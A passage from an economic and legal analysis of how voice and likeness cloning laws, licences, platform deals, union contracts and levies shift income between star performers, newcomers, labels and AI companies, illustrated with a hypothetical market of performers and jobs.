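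In *Private Ownership of Public Image* (1993), the law professor Michael Madow objected that the right of publicity moves wealth from ordinary consumers to a small group of already rich people. He doubted that stars needed the extra incentive, since most were well paid for acting, singing or playing sport. He also argued that a star's image is partly the work of journalists and fans, who get no share when the star sells it.

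The invented market supports Madow's view of which way the money moves. When everyone has a clone, giving performers control of their voices transfers $200,000 from buyers to the one star and nothing to the other hundred performers. But Madow was writing mainly about T-shirts, posters and advertisements, which were a sideline for most stars. A clone can replace the performance itself, which is the main source of income for a narrator or a dubbing actor.

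Many of the people who need the right are also far from rich. Shen Anyu, a Chinese narrator whose orders collapsed after copies of his voice spread, earned about 1,000 yuan a day at his best. Without the right, the money might not go to consumers, because a cloning company with few competitors could keep prices high and take the difference as profit. If the concern is only that stars earn too much, a government can tax them without letting others use their voices freely.

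Madow's objection is stronger against a broad right that lasts for decades after death than against a narrow one for living performers. The details of the right also matter a good deal for newcomers.

### Whom the right covers, and what counts as a copy

A right that covers only famous people leaves everyone else open to copying. In an earlier version of the market, the star had 700 jobs at $300 each, and three newcomers earned $10,000 each from niches where buyers preferred them. If the law protected only the star, anyone could clone the newcomers and offer their voices for free. Buyers would still use the newcomers' voices for 300 jobs, but the newcomers would earn nothing, and the star's share of income would rise from 87.5 to 100 percent.

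Giving everyone rights over their voice and face is better for newcomers, though stars gain more money from it. A court that awards only lost income will award very little to someone who never earned much. A fixed minimum payment for each violation makes a larger difference to unknown performers.

The rule on soundalikes also matters to performers who never use AI. The leading American case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When Midler refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backing singers, and told Hedwig to sound as much like Midler as possible. The appeals court held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

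The requirement that the singer be widely known favors stars, since an advertiser could have imitated Hedwig without breaking this rule. The requirement of deliberate imitation protects newcomers who naturally sound like somebody famous, but an advertiser may still avoid hiring them, even if it would almost certainly win in court. If an ordinary performer's work leaves the buyer $400 ahead, a 2 percent chance of a $25,000 lawsuit costs $500 on average, which is more than the buyer gains.

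A broad rule on resemblance can also remove a star's closest rivals from the market. Suppose cloning is free and a job is worth $1,020 to the buyer if the star's clone does it, or $1,000 if the clone of any of ten second-tier performers does, because they sound much like the star. Competition from them limits the star's price to the $20 difference. If the law stops them from selling clones of their own voices, the best free alternative is an ordinary performer's clone, worth $900. Without improving at all, the star can then charge $120 a job and earn $120,000 on 1,000 jobs instead of $20,000.

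### Selling the right and leaving it to heirs

A newcomer often has to sell rights before anyone knows what they are worth. If the law lets people permanently sell the rights to their voice, a singer might sign them away for $2,000 at 19 and still not own them when famous at 35. A ban on permanent sales, or a limit on the length of a licence, gives the singer another chance to bargain.

The limit also lowers what a buyer will pay today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ten years of steady income are worth about 61 percent of the same income forever, so a company that would pay $10,000 for permanent rights would pay about $6,100 for ten years. The few newcomers who succeed gain a great deal from getting their rights back, but most never become famous and may give up useful money now for rights that are worth little later.

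Companies might also become less willing to try unknown performers if they can't keep the successful ones. A ten-year limit probably wouldn't deter them much. In the example of the novice, keeping a successful performer at the old fee for one year gained the company ten times the cost of the trial, even after allowing for the nine in ten who fail.

Rights that last long after death mostly benefit the families of stars, because few other voices still have buyers by then. These rights do little to encourage performers. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar received 70 years after a performer's death is worth about three cents at the time of death, and even less when the performer is choosing a career.

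But a short term of protection can hurt newcomers. Suppose 100 buyers each need a voice for one job. Each values a newcomer's clone at $1,000, a dead star's at $1,050, and a free generic voice at $900. While the star's heirs charge $300 a job, the newcomer can charge almost $100 and earn almost $10,000 in total. Once the right expires, companies can offer the dead star's voice for free, and the newcomer gets no work. Songwriters and producers benefit, though, because they can use a famous voice for free.

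### Paul Lehrman, Linnea Sage and the cost of going to court

Legal rights over a voice or face are worth little to someone who can't afford to enforce them. A $50,000 lawsuit may make sense for a star whose clone earns $700,000 a year, but not for a narrator who makes $4,300 a year.

Judge Paul Oetken's opinion in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025) shows how the law can work for less famous performers. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, alleged that people working for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, hired them through the freelance site Fiverr without saying whom they represented. At Lehrman's request, they guaranteed that his recordings would be used only for a research project. They told Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. They paid him $1,200 and her $400.

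The actors say they discovered the clones through a podcast, in which an artificial voice sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman". The actors estimate that customers may have used Kyle Snow in thousands of projects, because it was the software's default voice. Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices weren't popular and that their sales were negligible.

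In July 2025, Oetken dismissed most of the actors' claims under federal trademark and copyright law. He let them continue under New York's right of publicity and consumer protection laws, and under contract law. Lovo had argued that New York's newer rule on digital replicas of dead people implied that the older statute didn't cover clones of the living. The judge disagreed because the older statute already protected living people's identities and a voice clone is a recognisable representation of a person, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). At this stage he had to assume the actors' account was true, so the ruling didn't establish that Lovo had done what they alleged.

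Lovo then filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the lawsuit in May 2026, two years after it began. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The actors had also sued on behalf of other performers, and Lovo has claimed to have used "1000s of voices" to create its software. If 1,000 people divided what was left after those liabilities, each would get about $227 before lawyers' fees, just over half of what Lovo had paid Sage for her recordings.

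A star faces the same problem when a small company makes the copies. But a star can pay people to find copies, ask platforms to remove them and take action against the larger companies that use them.

### Tennessee, California, New York and Denmark

The United States has no general federal right to one's voice or face, so protection varies by state. The main rules differ in what they treat as a copy and in how long heirs keep control. The table also includes the Danish government's 2025 proposal and the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress.

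| Law or proposal | What it treats as a copy of a voice | How long the right lasts after death |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | The real voice or a simulation | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
| California | The real voice by statute; deliberate imitation under *Midler*; digital replicas of the dead | 70 years |
| New York | The real voice and, under the *Lovo* ruling, a clone | 40 years |
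| Denmark, 2025 proposal | A realistic digital imitation | 50 years |
| NO FAKES Act | A highly realistic, computer-generated replica | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, goes furthest on soundalikes. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify with a specific person, whether or not that person made it. The law also applies to companies that supply software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract, which helps singers who couldn't pay for a case themselves.

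In Tennessee, a performer's heirs can keep the rights to the performer's voice and likeness indefinitely if they keep using them commercially. This gives the longest protection to people who were already famous, because Elvis Presley's estate can easily meet that condition, while the family of a session singer whose records went out of print would struggle to.

California's older statute covers the use of a living person's actual voice in advertising and on products. It didn't help Midler because Ford had used Hedwig's voice, so the court relied on judge-made law. Two newer statutes took effect in January 2025. One requires the consent of a dead star's heirs for digital replicas in films, television and sound recordings, and violators owe at least $10,000.

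The other Californian statute is more useful to working performers. It voids a contract term that lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, if the term doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. Stars nearly always have lawyers, so the law mostly protects beginners. New York adopted a similar rule at about the same time.

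New York's statute for living people dates from 1903 and applies to advertising and trade. Oetken still applied it to AI, but because it is limited to commercial use, it may not cover every song or film that contains a clone. A separate state law protects the dead only if their voice or likeness had commercial value, which excludes almost everybody who wasn't well known.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. The proposal also gave performers additional protection for their performances, and made exceptions for parody and satire. Because it dealt with digital imitations, a Danish singer who naturally sounded like a star could keep performing on stage. A clone of that singer's voice would be harder to judge, because listeners might recognise either the singer or the star in it.

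### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would leave existing state laws, such as Tennessee's, in place. The bill introduced in May 2026 is the fourth version in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, though some senators still had concerns about free speech (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026).

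The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the committee sent to the full Senate, doesn't let living people sell the right to their voice and likeness outright, and creditors can't take it from them in bankruptcy. People can license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for anyone under 18 can last at most five years, ends when they turn 18 and needs a court's approval. These rules would help the child voice actors whose agents have been campaigning against AI clauses.

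The ten-year limit on licences is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the bill stops a company from asking for another ten years when the first ten run out. A publisher can also keep selling what it made with the clone during the licence, so a narrator's new audiobooks might have to compete with a thousand old ones in the same voice. The limits don't apply to licences under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas.

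The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the right would do artists little good. Its *Tell Congress* argues that performers can easily sign the right away, and that big studios and record labels will almost certainly make them do so. This objection is strongest for newcomers, because a label can refuse to sign a beginner who wants to keep the right but can't easily refuse a star. Even so, a beginner who signs away the right for ten years is better off than one with no right, whose voice anyone can copy. The RIAA, which represents the American record industry, supports the bill and calls it "measured" and "vetted". RIAA members would gain from a clause that lets labels sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract.

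Heirs would keep the right for ten years after a person's death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they had recently authorised some public use of the voice or likeness. The committee's version makes renewal much easier, because a recording or film that is still on sale counts as use. An obscure singer's family could qualify with one album on a streaming service, but they would have to know about the rule and file the form on time, while a star's estate has people to do that.

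The right would also apply to people who died before the law took effect. The heirs of someone who had been dead for at least ten years would have 90 days to register, if they could show recent authorised use. Under the 70-year limit, Marilyn Monroe's estate could keep control until 2032 and Judy Garland's until 2039. James Dean died in 1955, so the bill would not protect his voice and face.

The penalties include fixed minimum amounts, which matter most to people whose losses are small. A person who publishes an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company would usually owe at least $25,000. An online service that made no honest effort to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. Victims could instead claim their losses plus the copier's profits if that came to more, as it probably would for a film star. In the invented market, $25,000 is an ordinary narrator's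 minimum pay for 50 jobs. A losing defendant would normally also pay the victim's legal fees, but that doesn't help if the defendant is bankrupt.

A newcomer who naturally sounds like a star could sing freely in person, because the bill covers only computer-generated replicas. Cloning their own voice would be riskier, because the bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the other person isn't publicly recognised or has a voice with no commercial value. A star whose clone happened to sound like an unknown narrator could therefore use that defence, but the narrator couldn't use it against the star.

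The narrator could also contest the claim on other grounds. The star would have to show that listeners could readily identify the voice as the star's, and that the narrator knew the work was an unauthorised replica or had avoided finding out. A narrator who had trained the clone only on their own recordings could reasonably reply that it was a replica of their own voice. A court might well accept that, but the dispute would probably start on a streaming service or video platform.

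Platforms would have to remove a replica as soon as practicable after receiving a valid complaint, and many would also have to block identical copies uploaded later. The person who posted the work could object, but only with a signature witnessed by a notary. The platform would have to wait at least 14 days after receiving the objection to restore the work, and could not restore it if the complainant sued. American plays of "I Run" grew about twelvefold in a week, so a newcomer whose song was offline for two weeks could lose most of the audience for a hit. A star with millions of followers could more easily bring listeners back.

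Each false complaint or false objection would carry a penalty of at least $25,000. This should discourage stars' lawyers from sending complaints about every similar voice. It might also scare beginners out of objecting, because they can afford $25,000 far less easily than a star's record company can.

On 30 September, the bill's co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it, raising free speech objections, although he had voted for it in committee. He asked whether it might apply to satire from sites such as The Onion, or to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that it posed no threat to free speech. Chris Coons, the Democratic co-sponsor,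 called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

The bill exempts satire, parody, news and criticism, so The Onion would have a good defence in court. Cruz's concern is more convincing for platforms. After a complaint about a satirical clone, a platform has to judge whether the exemption applies, and may have to pay if it wrongly leaves the clone up. The bill reduces the penalty for a platform that reasonably believes the material isn't a replica, but a good satirical clone is plainly a replica. The cautious choice is to take it down, and an unknown comedian has less chance than The Onion of persuading the platform to put it back.

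## Licensing terms and how the money is divided

A star who controls the rights to a clone usually needs a platform to run it and find buyers. The licence between the star and the platform determines how much of the buyers' money the star receives.

### Fees per use, flat fees and buyouts

Suppose only the star in the market with 1,000 jobs has a clone, so buyers will pay almost $700 a job for it. The star licenses the clone to three platforms and charges each one $690 per job. No platform can charge less than that without losing money. Competition leaves the platforms hardly any profit, but the star earns $690,000.

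If each platform instead pays once for unlimited use, each extra job costs it nothing. The three platforms then undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the clone, which is zero in this example. A platform that expects this won't pay much for a licence its rivals can also buy. But a platform with exclusive rights can charge almost $700 a job, so it can afford a flat fee of up to about $700,000. Large flat fees therefore tend to come with exclusivity.

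The star gets most of that $700,000 only if several platforms want the exclusive rights, much as the television entertainers Koenig studied gained most where stations competed for them. A platform with no rival might offer little more than the $16,000 the star earned in person.

A percentage of the price protects the star less than a fixed fee per use. If each platform owes the star half of whatever it charges, it can cut its price to $10 and owe only $5. Competing platforms have an incentive to keep cutting prices, and the star's payment per use falls with them.

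| Licence | Price of a job | What the star can expect |
|---|---|---|
| $690 per job, three platforms | $690 | $690,000 |
| Half of the price, three platforms | near $0 | near $0 |
| Flat fee, three platforms | near $0 | near $0 |
| Flat fee, one platform, several bidders | $700 | up to $700,000 |
| Flat fee, one platform, no other bidder | $700 | perhaps $16,000 |

The star's voice is used for all 1,000 jobs in every row. Real platforms differ in sound quality and convenience, so competition probably wouldn't push their prices to zero.

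Flat fees also encourage overuse. A platform whose rights end after three years has no reason to care what the voice will be worth after that. If it has to pay for each job, it at least has a reason to skip jobs that bring in very little.

A buyout is a single payment for all future use. Suppose one beginner in 100 will become a star whose clone earns $700,000, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A company that buys all 100 voices for $2,000 each spends $200,000 and makes a $500,000 profit. The beginner who becomes famous gets the same $2,000 as the other 99.

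If companies compete for beginners, though, the price of each voice could rise to nearly $7,000. Performers as a group would then lose almost nothing, and they would share the money equally instead of one person getting it all. Buyouts can therefore make performers' incomes less concentrated while the use of voices stays just as concentrated. But beginners rarely attract many bidders, so the buyer is likely to keep much of the gain unless the law limits how long a licence can last, as the NO FAKES Act would.

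### What performers could sign in late 2026

The deals range from label platforms to one-off sales. The table includes BMG, a German music company; Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians; and Khaby Lame, the most-followed person on TikTok.

| Arrangement | Who can join | Who consents | How payment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal with ElevenLabs | Universal's artists | The artist | Undisclosed |
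| Spotify's remix tool | Artists whose label or distributor has a deal | The label or distributor, then the artist | Share of the royalty pool |
| Suno with Warner and BMG | Artists in the partners' catalogues | The label for training, the artist for later products | Share of Suno's revenue, through the label |
| ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace | Selected famous people and estates | The star or estate | Undisclosed |
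| ElevenLabs' Voice Library | Anyone whose clone passes a review | The speaker | By use |
| Symphonic's AI programme | Artists it distributes | The artist, for a whole account | 80 percent of net receipts |
| Khaby Lame's sale | One person | Lame and his co-owners | Company shares |

Some of these deals license training data rather than a clone. Suno, like Symphonic's partners, mainly wants recordings to train general models, whose output needn't sound like any particular musician. Like generic synthetic voices, these models compete with the performers whose recordings helped train them.

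### Label platforms

Universal and ElevenLabs announced their agreement on 10 September 2026. ElevenLabs said fans would be able to make remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences", which might include singing in an artist's cloned voice. Only artists who opt in will take part, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026), but the companies gave no price or launch date. Universal is also developing a platform with the song generator Udio and has licensed music to Spotify, Nvidia and the AI company Klay.

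Spotify's planned tool will let paying subscribers turn a folk song into a dance track, for example, or hear a song as if another artist were covering it. *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. Besides Universal, Spotify has signed the publisher Kobalt, the distributor Believe, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels.

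Spotify's tool would let fans remix a star's music, but the royalties would go to the artist behind the original song, and newcomers would earn nothing. Under Grimes's offer, by contrast, the person who makes a song with her voice keeps half of the recording royalties. It is unclear what a singer would earn under Spotify's tool when a fan uses their voice on someone else's song.

Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, said in November that the service would pay for remix plays from the same pool as other songs, according to *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). This could reduce payments to artists who don't take part. In the earlier example of streaming fraud, a service shared $1,000 among 100,000 plays, of which a star had 10,000 and a beginner 100. If remixes bring the star 5,000 extra plays, the star's payment rises from $100 to about $143, and the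 beginner's falls from $1 to about 95 cents, even though the beginner still has 100 plays.

The service could prevent that loss by putting $50 of the subscribers' extra fees into the pool, which would bring the rate back to one cent a play. Luiga said Spotify also wants to earn money from the feature itself, but the company hasn't published how it would share that money.

Spotify also plans to credit remix plays to the original track on its charts. Researchers who use those charts to measure concentration may then see established songs gaining partly because of fans' remixes.

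The artists who benefit may not be today's biggest stars. One person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that some veteran acts had been easier to sign. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, has pitched the tool to artists from the 1980s and 1990s as a way to increase their share of the pool. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, said in October that she would never use AI in her music. If singers like her stay out, the tool could move money from current stars to former ones. It probably wouldn't move money to beginners, since fans mostly remix songs they already know.

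Luiga said the tool was ready but too few artists had agreed to take part. He saw no sense in launching without enough of them, and said Universal was working to persuade its artists. An opt-in therefore gives famous artists bargaining power that unknown singers lack, because only a famous artist's refusal can delay a product.

Suno's arrangement leaves more to the labels. Suno released its v6 models on 9 September in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe. *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that the training data include nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno over its older models. Warner chose which of its recordings Suno could use (ArtistDirect, *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships*, 2026). Individual artists can opt in to later products and be paid for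 them. Suno plans to include paid fan remixes among those products (The Rundown AI, *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes*, 2026).

ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) adds that the partners receive part of Suno's revenue from the first day and decide how to divide it among artists. The article misdates the Believe deal by a year, so its account of the payments needs some caution. If that account is right, an artist could contribute to the model and have no say over how much they receive.

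### Famous voices and ordinary ones

ElevenLabs runs two markets for voices. One of them, the Iconic Marketplace, opened in November 2025 with the voices of Michael Caine and more than 25 other famous people, including Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the late mathematician Alan Turing. Companies have to request access to a voice, and agencies such as CMG Worldwide bring in the estates of dead stars, according to ElevenLabs. The company hasn't published prices.

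According to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices*, stars and estates get paid and can veto uses. The veto limits both overexposure and concentration of use, because somebody has to consider each request. The owner of a famous clone probably can't vet a thousand contracts in a day, even though the clone can narrate a thousand books in that time.

The Voice Library is open to anyone who uploads a fine-tuned clone that passes a review. The company checks submissions for references to celebrities, which should make it hard for strangers to sell copies of stars there. Owners earn money each time a customer uses their voice, and they set conditions on that use.

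By about May 2026, owners had earned more than $22 million in total, twice as much as six months earlier, according to ElevenLabs. More than 10,400 people were earning money from the library. They had averaged at most about $2,100 each since payouts began, and roughly $1,060 in the latest six months.

ElevenLabs hasn't published how unequally it divides this money. Simon Patrick, a British audiobook producer, makes a full-time living from his voice, and his daughter Abby earned enough from hers to leave her job and write novels. The actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting. The company presumably picked its most successful cases, but they show that people who aren't famous can earn a living this way.

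The average also appears to hide large differences. If 100 people had made $50,000 each in those six months, they would have received about 45 percent of the money, and the other 10,300 would have averaged around $580. A library without celebrities can produce its own stars, because customers can all choose the same popular voice.

The payments may be small compared with what the same work used to cost. Patrick said an audiobook cost him over $3,000 to produce before he used AI, while ElevenLabs says authors can now make one with a library voice for under $100. Even if the voice's owner received the whole $100, it would take 30 books to equal the cost of one earlier production. But many of those 30 books would never have had an audio edition otherwise, and the $3,000 paid for more than the narrator.

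Owners of library voices also have limited control over their pay. Under the library's contract, the default rate depends on factors that ElevenLabs chooses, such as the customer's subscription and the amount of text. An owner can get a higher rate by agreeing to a longer notice period, of up to two years, during which customers can keep using the voice after the owner withdraws it. Owners earn nothing when customers on the free plan use their voices, according to ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?*

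A smaller rival, Kits AI (2024), published an exact rate in *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation*, promising voice owners 20 cents for every minute of audio that customers download. The company only pays out balances of at least $10, so an owner needs 50 downloaded minutes to get anything. The fee is fixed, so the owner would earn the same per minute if Kits cut its prices.

Famous people can also profit from cloning without licensing their own voices. The actors Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria have invested in ElevenLabs, which investors valued at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). If the company grows, they make money no matter whose voices its customers choose. Income could then become more concentrated among stars even if customers used stars' voices for a smaller share of their work.

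### Independent musicians

Symphonic agreed in November 2026 to let its musicians license recordings to Sonilo, a company whose software makes soundtracks for videos. The two companies haven't published the price. Under Symphonic's general AI programme, artists receive 80 percent of the net revenue it collects, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026). That is a generous percentage, but there is no guaranteed minimum, so artists will earn very little if Symphonic collects very little.

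An artist has to enter their whole Symphonic account in the programme and can't freely leave during their contract. Some licences continue after the contract ends, and nobody can simply remove a song from a model already trained on it. These terms are close to a buyout, except that the artist doesn't know the price in advance.

Believe first asks artists whether they want to hear about AI deals, and those who say yes can then accept or refuse Spotify's remix tool. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) notes that the announcement included no royalty rate, so artists can't yet tell how much they would earn by agreeing.

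How a company divides its payments for training data matters a lot to unknown musicians. If it pays the same for every recording, a beginner's song earns as much as a hit. If it pays according to how often customers use music like each artist's, most of the money will probably go to artists who are already popular. Sonilo offers reports that attribute its output to the musicians who contributed, which would make payment by use possible.

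### Khaby Lame's $975 million in shares

The largest reported sale of a likeness also covered other assets, so its price does not show what the likeness alone was worth. In January 2026, Khaby Lame, a silent comedian with more than 160 million TikTok followers, agreed to sell his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings of Hong Kong for $975 million. Fortune (2026) reports that the sale included his endorsements and online shopping business as well as the right to develop a clone with his image, voice and behaviour. Rich Sparkle would have exclusive use of the clone for 36 months.

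Marketing-Interactive's *Khaby Lame sells creator venture to Rich Sparkle in US$975m deal* reports that Rich Sparkle promised to pay entirely in its own shares and that Lame was only one of several sellers. The buyer promised 75 million new shares, which works out at $13 each. Its market value implies that it had only about 15 million shares before the deal, so the sellers would have owned more than four-fifths of the combined company. Most of the $975 million therefore depended on what investors thought Lame's business was worth.

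TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reports that the shares reached $150 soon after the announcement and had dropped to $8.52 about three months later. The sale still hadn't closed as of a 31 March filing. Two people in finance and media told TheWrap they suspected a scheme to inflate the share price, though one doubted Lame had knowingly taken part. Lame had remained quiet about the deal as of June, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*.

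Lame's deal is poor evidence of what a star's clone can earn. The promoters had predicted $4 billion in sales from his likeness, but nobody seems to have paid him anything close to $975 million in cash. Edward Klaris, a lawyer interviewed by TheWrap, advised creators to ask for guaranteed minimum royalties. A star with Lame's following can probably get them, but a beginner may have to accept a share of uncertain future profits.

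### Union contracts and minimum fees

The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargains for minimum terms that apply to unknown performers as well as stars. Its 2023 contract with film and television studios required a studio that used a performer's digital replica to pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. That rule removed most of the wage savings from using a replica.

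The 2025 contract for commercials goes further. According to SAG-AFTRA, a producer needs the performer's informed consent to use a replica and has to pay one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and running the advertisement. DLA Piper (2025) adds that producers must normally give 48 hours' notice before the session for making or using the replica. Producers can get advance consent for future commercials only if they provide a reasonably specific description of the performance.

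The market with 1,000 jobs shows why it matters whether a replica costs the same as hiring a person or costs more. Suppose every performer has a perfect, free clone but still won't work in person for less than $500.

| Minimum fee for a cloned job | Star's jobs | Star's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $500 | 1,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| $750 | 800 | $640,000 | $120,000 |

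With no minimum fee, competition from second-tier clones limits the star to $200 a job. A $500 minimum stops those rivals from charging less, so the star can charge almost $700 and still win every job. The minimum raises the star's income by $500,000 and gives the other performers nothing.

A minimum clone fee of $750, one and a half times the human fee, protects the second tier's jobs. The star's clone would have to cost less than $700 to take them, which the rule forbids, so those ten performers keep their 200 jobs in person at $600 each. The star charges almost $800 for each of the remaining jobs.

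The higher minimum helps ordinary performers most when clones are flawed. Without a minimum, a star's clone worth $850 to buyers, priced just under $450, took 780 jobs from the ninety ordinary performers. At the $750 minimum, buyers would gain only $100 from using the clone but $400 from hiring one of the ninety, so nobody would use the clone and all ninety would keep their work. At that price, a clone would have to be worth more than $1,150 to take their jobs.

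Minimum fees for clones can backfire if they don't cover generic voices. When a generic voice worth $900 was free, the star could charge $300. If a $750 minimum applied only to the star's clone, every buyer would use the generic voice and the star would earn nothing. SAG-AFTRA seems to have anticipated this problem, since the commercials contract also aims to remove the economic advantages of using entirely synthetic performers.

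The union's newest film and television contract also covers synthetic performers. Members approved the four-year contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role must show that it would add "significant additional value" over both a human and a digital replica of a union member. The contract doesn't define that phrase. If the two sides can't agree on terms, an arbitrator can award more than a human performer would have earned, which makes synthetic performers riskier for producers.

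SAG-AFTRA also negotiated a 2024 agreement directly with the voice company Replica Studios. The company needed a performer's consent before building a clone and fresh permission for each new kind of use, and the licence expired unless the performer renewed it. Thackray (2026), in *Lalu's Corner*, argues that music has nothing close to these public terms.

Union terms apply only to work covered by a union contract. Wolters Kluwer's *Performers’ rights in the age of generative AI* says that performers in Britain can transfer their economic rights to a producer and have no legal mechanism to recover them. Streaming services increasingly offer buyouts as standard, according to the article, often on terms that performers can't negotiate. Stars can usually still negotiate, so this weakness in the law mostly harms other performers.

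### How much the labels keep

In June 2026, artists' and managers' groups from North America, Europe and Australasia published an open letter about AI deals. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) reports that, according to the groups, some companies were notifying artists under contract that they would be included in AI uses unless they objected. The groups also said new artists had to accept broad AI clauses in their contracts to sign at all.

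The groups demanded specific consent for each use and a clear statement of what percentage goes to the artist, the label and the AI company. They also asked labels not to treat AI revenue as a general company asset. The letter comes from one side of the negotiation, but it helps explain how a public promise of opt-in differs from what a new artist experiences. If a label won't sign a singer who refuses the AI clause, the singer's consent is only formal.

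Suppose a label receives $1 million from an AI platform, keeps 75 percent and divides the remaining $250,000 among 100 artists. If the most popular artist gets 40 percent of the artists' money, that is $100,000, or only 10 percent of the total. Comparing only the performers' incomes would draw attention to the star's share but leave out the $750,000 that the label kept.

The label could also give each of the 100 artists $2,500. Their incomes would then be equal, but the label would still have three-quarters of the money. A less concentrated distribution among artists therefore does not prove that they are getting a fair share.

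The percentages in these deals aren't public, so outsiders can't say how much more the labels get than their artists. Labels will probably keep the largest share when artists have little choice about signing. Spotify's trouble recruiting established stars suggests that labels have less power over them. But labels and distributors also help little-known artists, because a platform is unlikely to negotiate separately with thousands of them.

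### Collective licences and levies

Under a collective licence, one organisation licenses many performers at once and shares out the money. Songwriters have long used collecting societies this way. One of these societies, Germany's GEMA, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich in July 2026, and societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued the company. Those cases concern songs, so winning them wouldn't by itself produce payments for singers' voices.

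Suppose all 101 performers in the invented market join a society that charges $300 for each cloned job, whichever voice the buyer chooses. Every buyer picks the star, and the society collects $300,000 for 1,000 jobs. How the society divides that money doesn't affect which voices buyers use, but it greatly affects what each performer earns.

| Rule | The star gets | Each other performer gets |
|---|---|---|
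| By use | $300,000 | $0 |
| Half by use, half equally | about $151,500 | about $1,500 |
| Equally | about $3,000 | about $3,000 |

The star has a strong reason to leave under any of these rules. While the others charge $300, the star could leave, charge almost $500 and still win every job, earning nearly $500,000 and leaving the society with nothing. A voluntary society that charges the same for everyone therefore suits performers whose voices are about equally valuable. To redistribute money from stars, the society would need compulsory membership, which conflicts with the demand that every performer should be free to say no.

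A levy is a charge that AI companies or their customers must pay whether or not they copy an identifiable person. It can raise money even when they use generic voices, which seem to have caused most of performers' losses so far. But its effect depends on what it covers.

In the earlier case where the star has the only clone, the star can charge $300 because a generic voice is free. A $50 levy on generic voices alone would let the star charge $350. All the buyers would still choose the star, so the levy would raise no money for other performers and the star would earn an extra $50,000. If the levy covered the star's clone too, buyers would pay $350, the star would keep $300, and the fund would receive $50,000. An equal split among the 101 performers would give each about $495.

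A levy would have to be much higher to make up for lost work. At $390 a job, paid only to the ninety lowest-ranked performers, it would replace everything they earned before cloning. Buyers would still gain about $510 on each job, compared with $400 originally. But the second tier would get nothing, and the fund would pay people for work they no longer did.

The administrators of a levy would also have to decide who counts as a performer. About 13 million people have uploaded a track to Spotify, so an equal split of $100 million would give each of them less than $8. Splitting it among only the 250,000 whom Spotify considers professionals or aspiring professionals would give each $400, but Spotify bases that estimate partly on whether artists already have an audience. A rule strict enough to make the payments useful could therefore exclude many of the newcomers the levy was meant to help.
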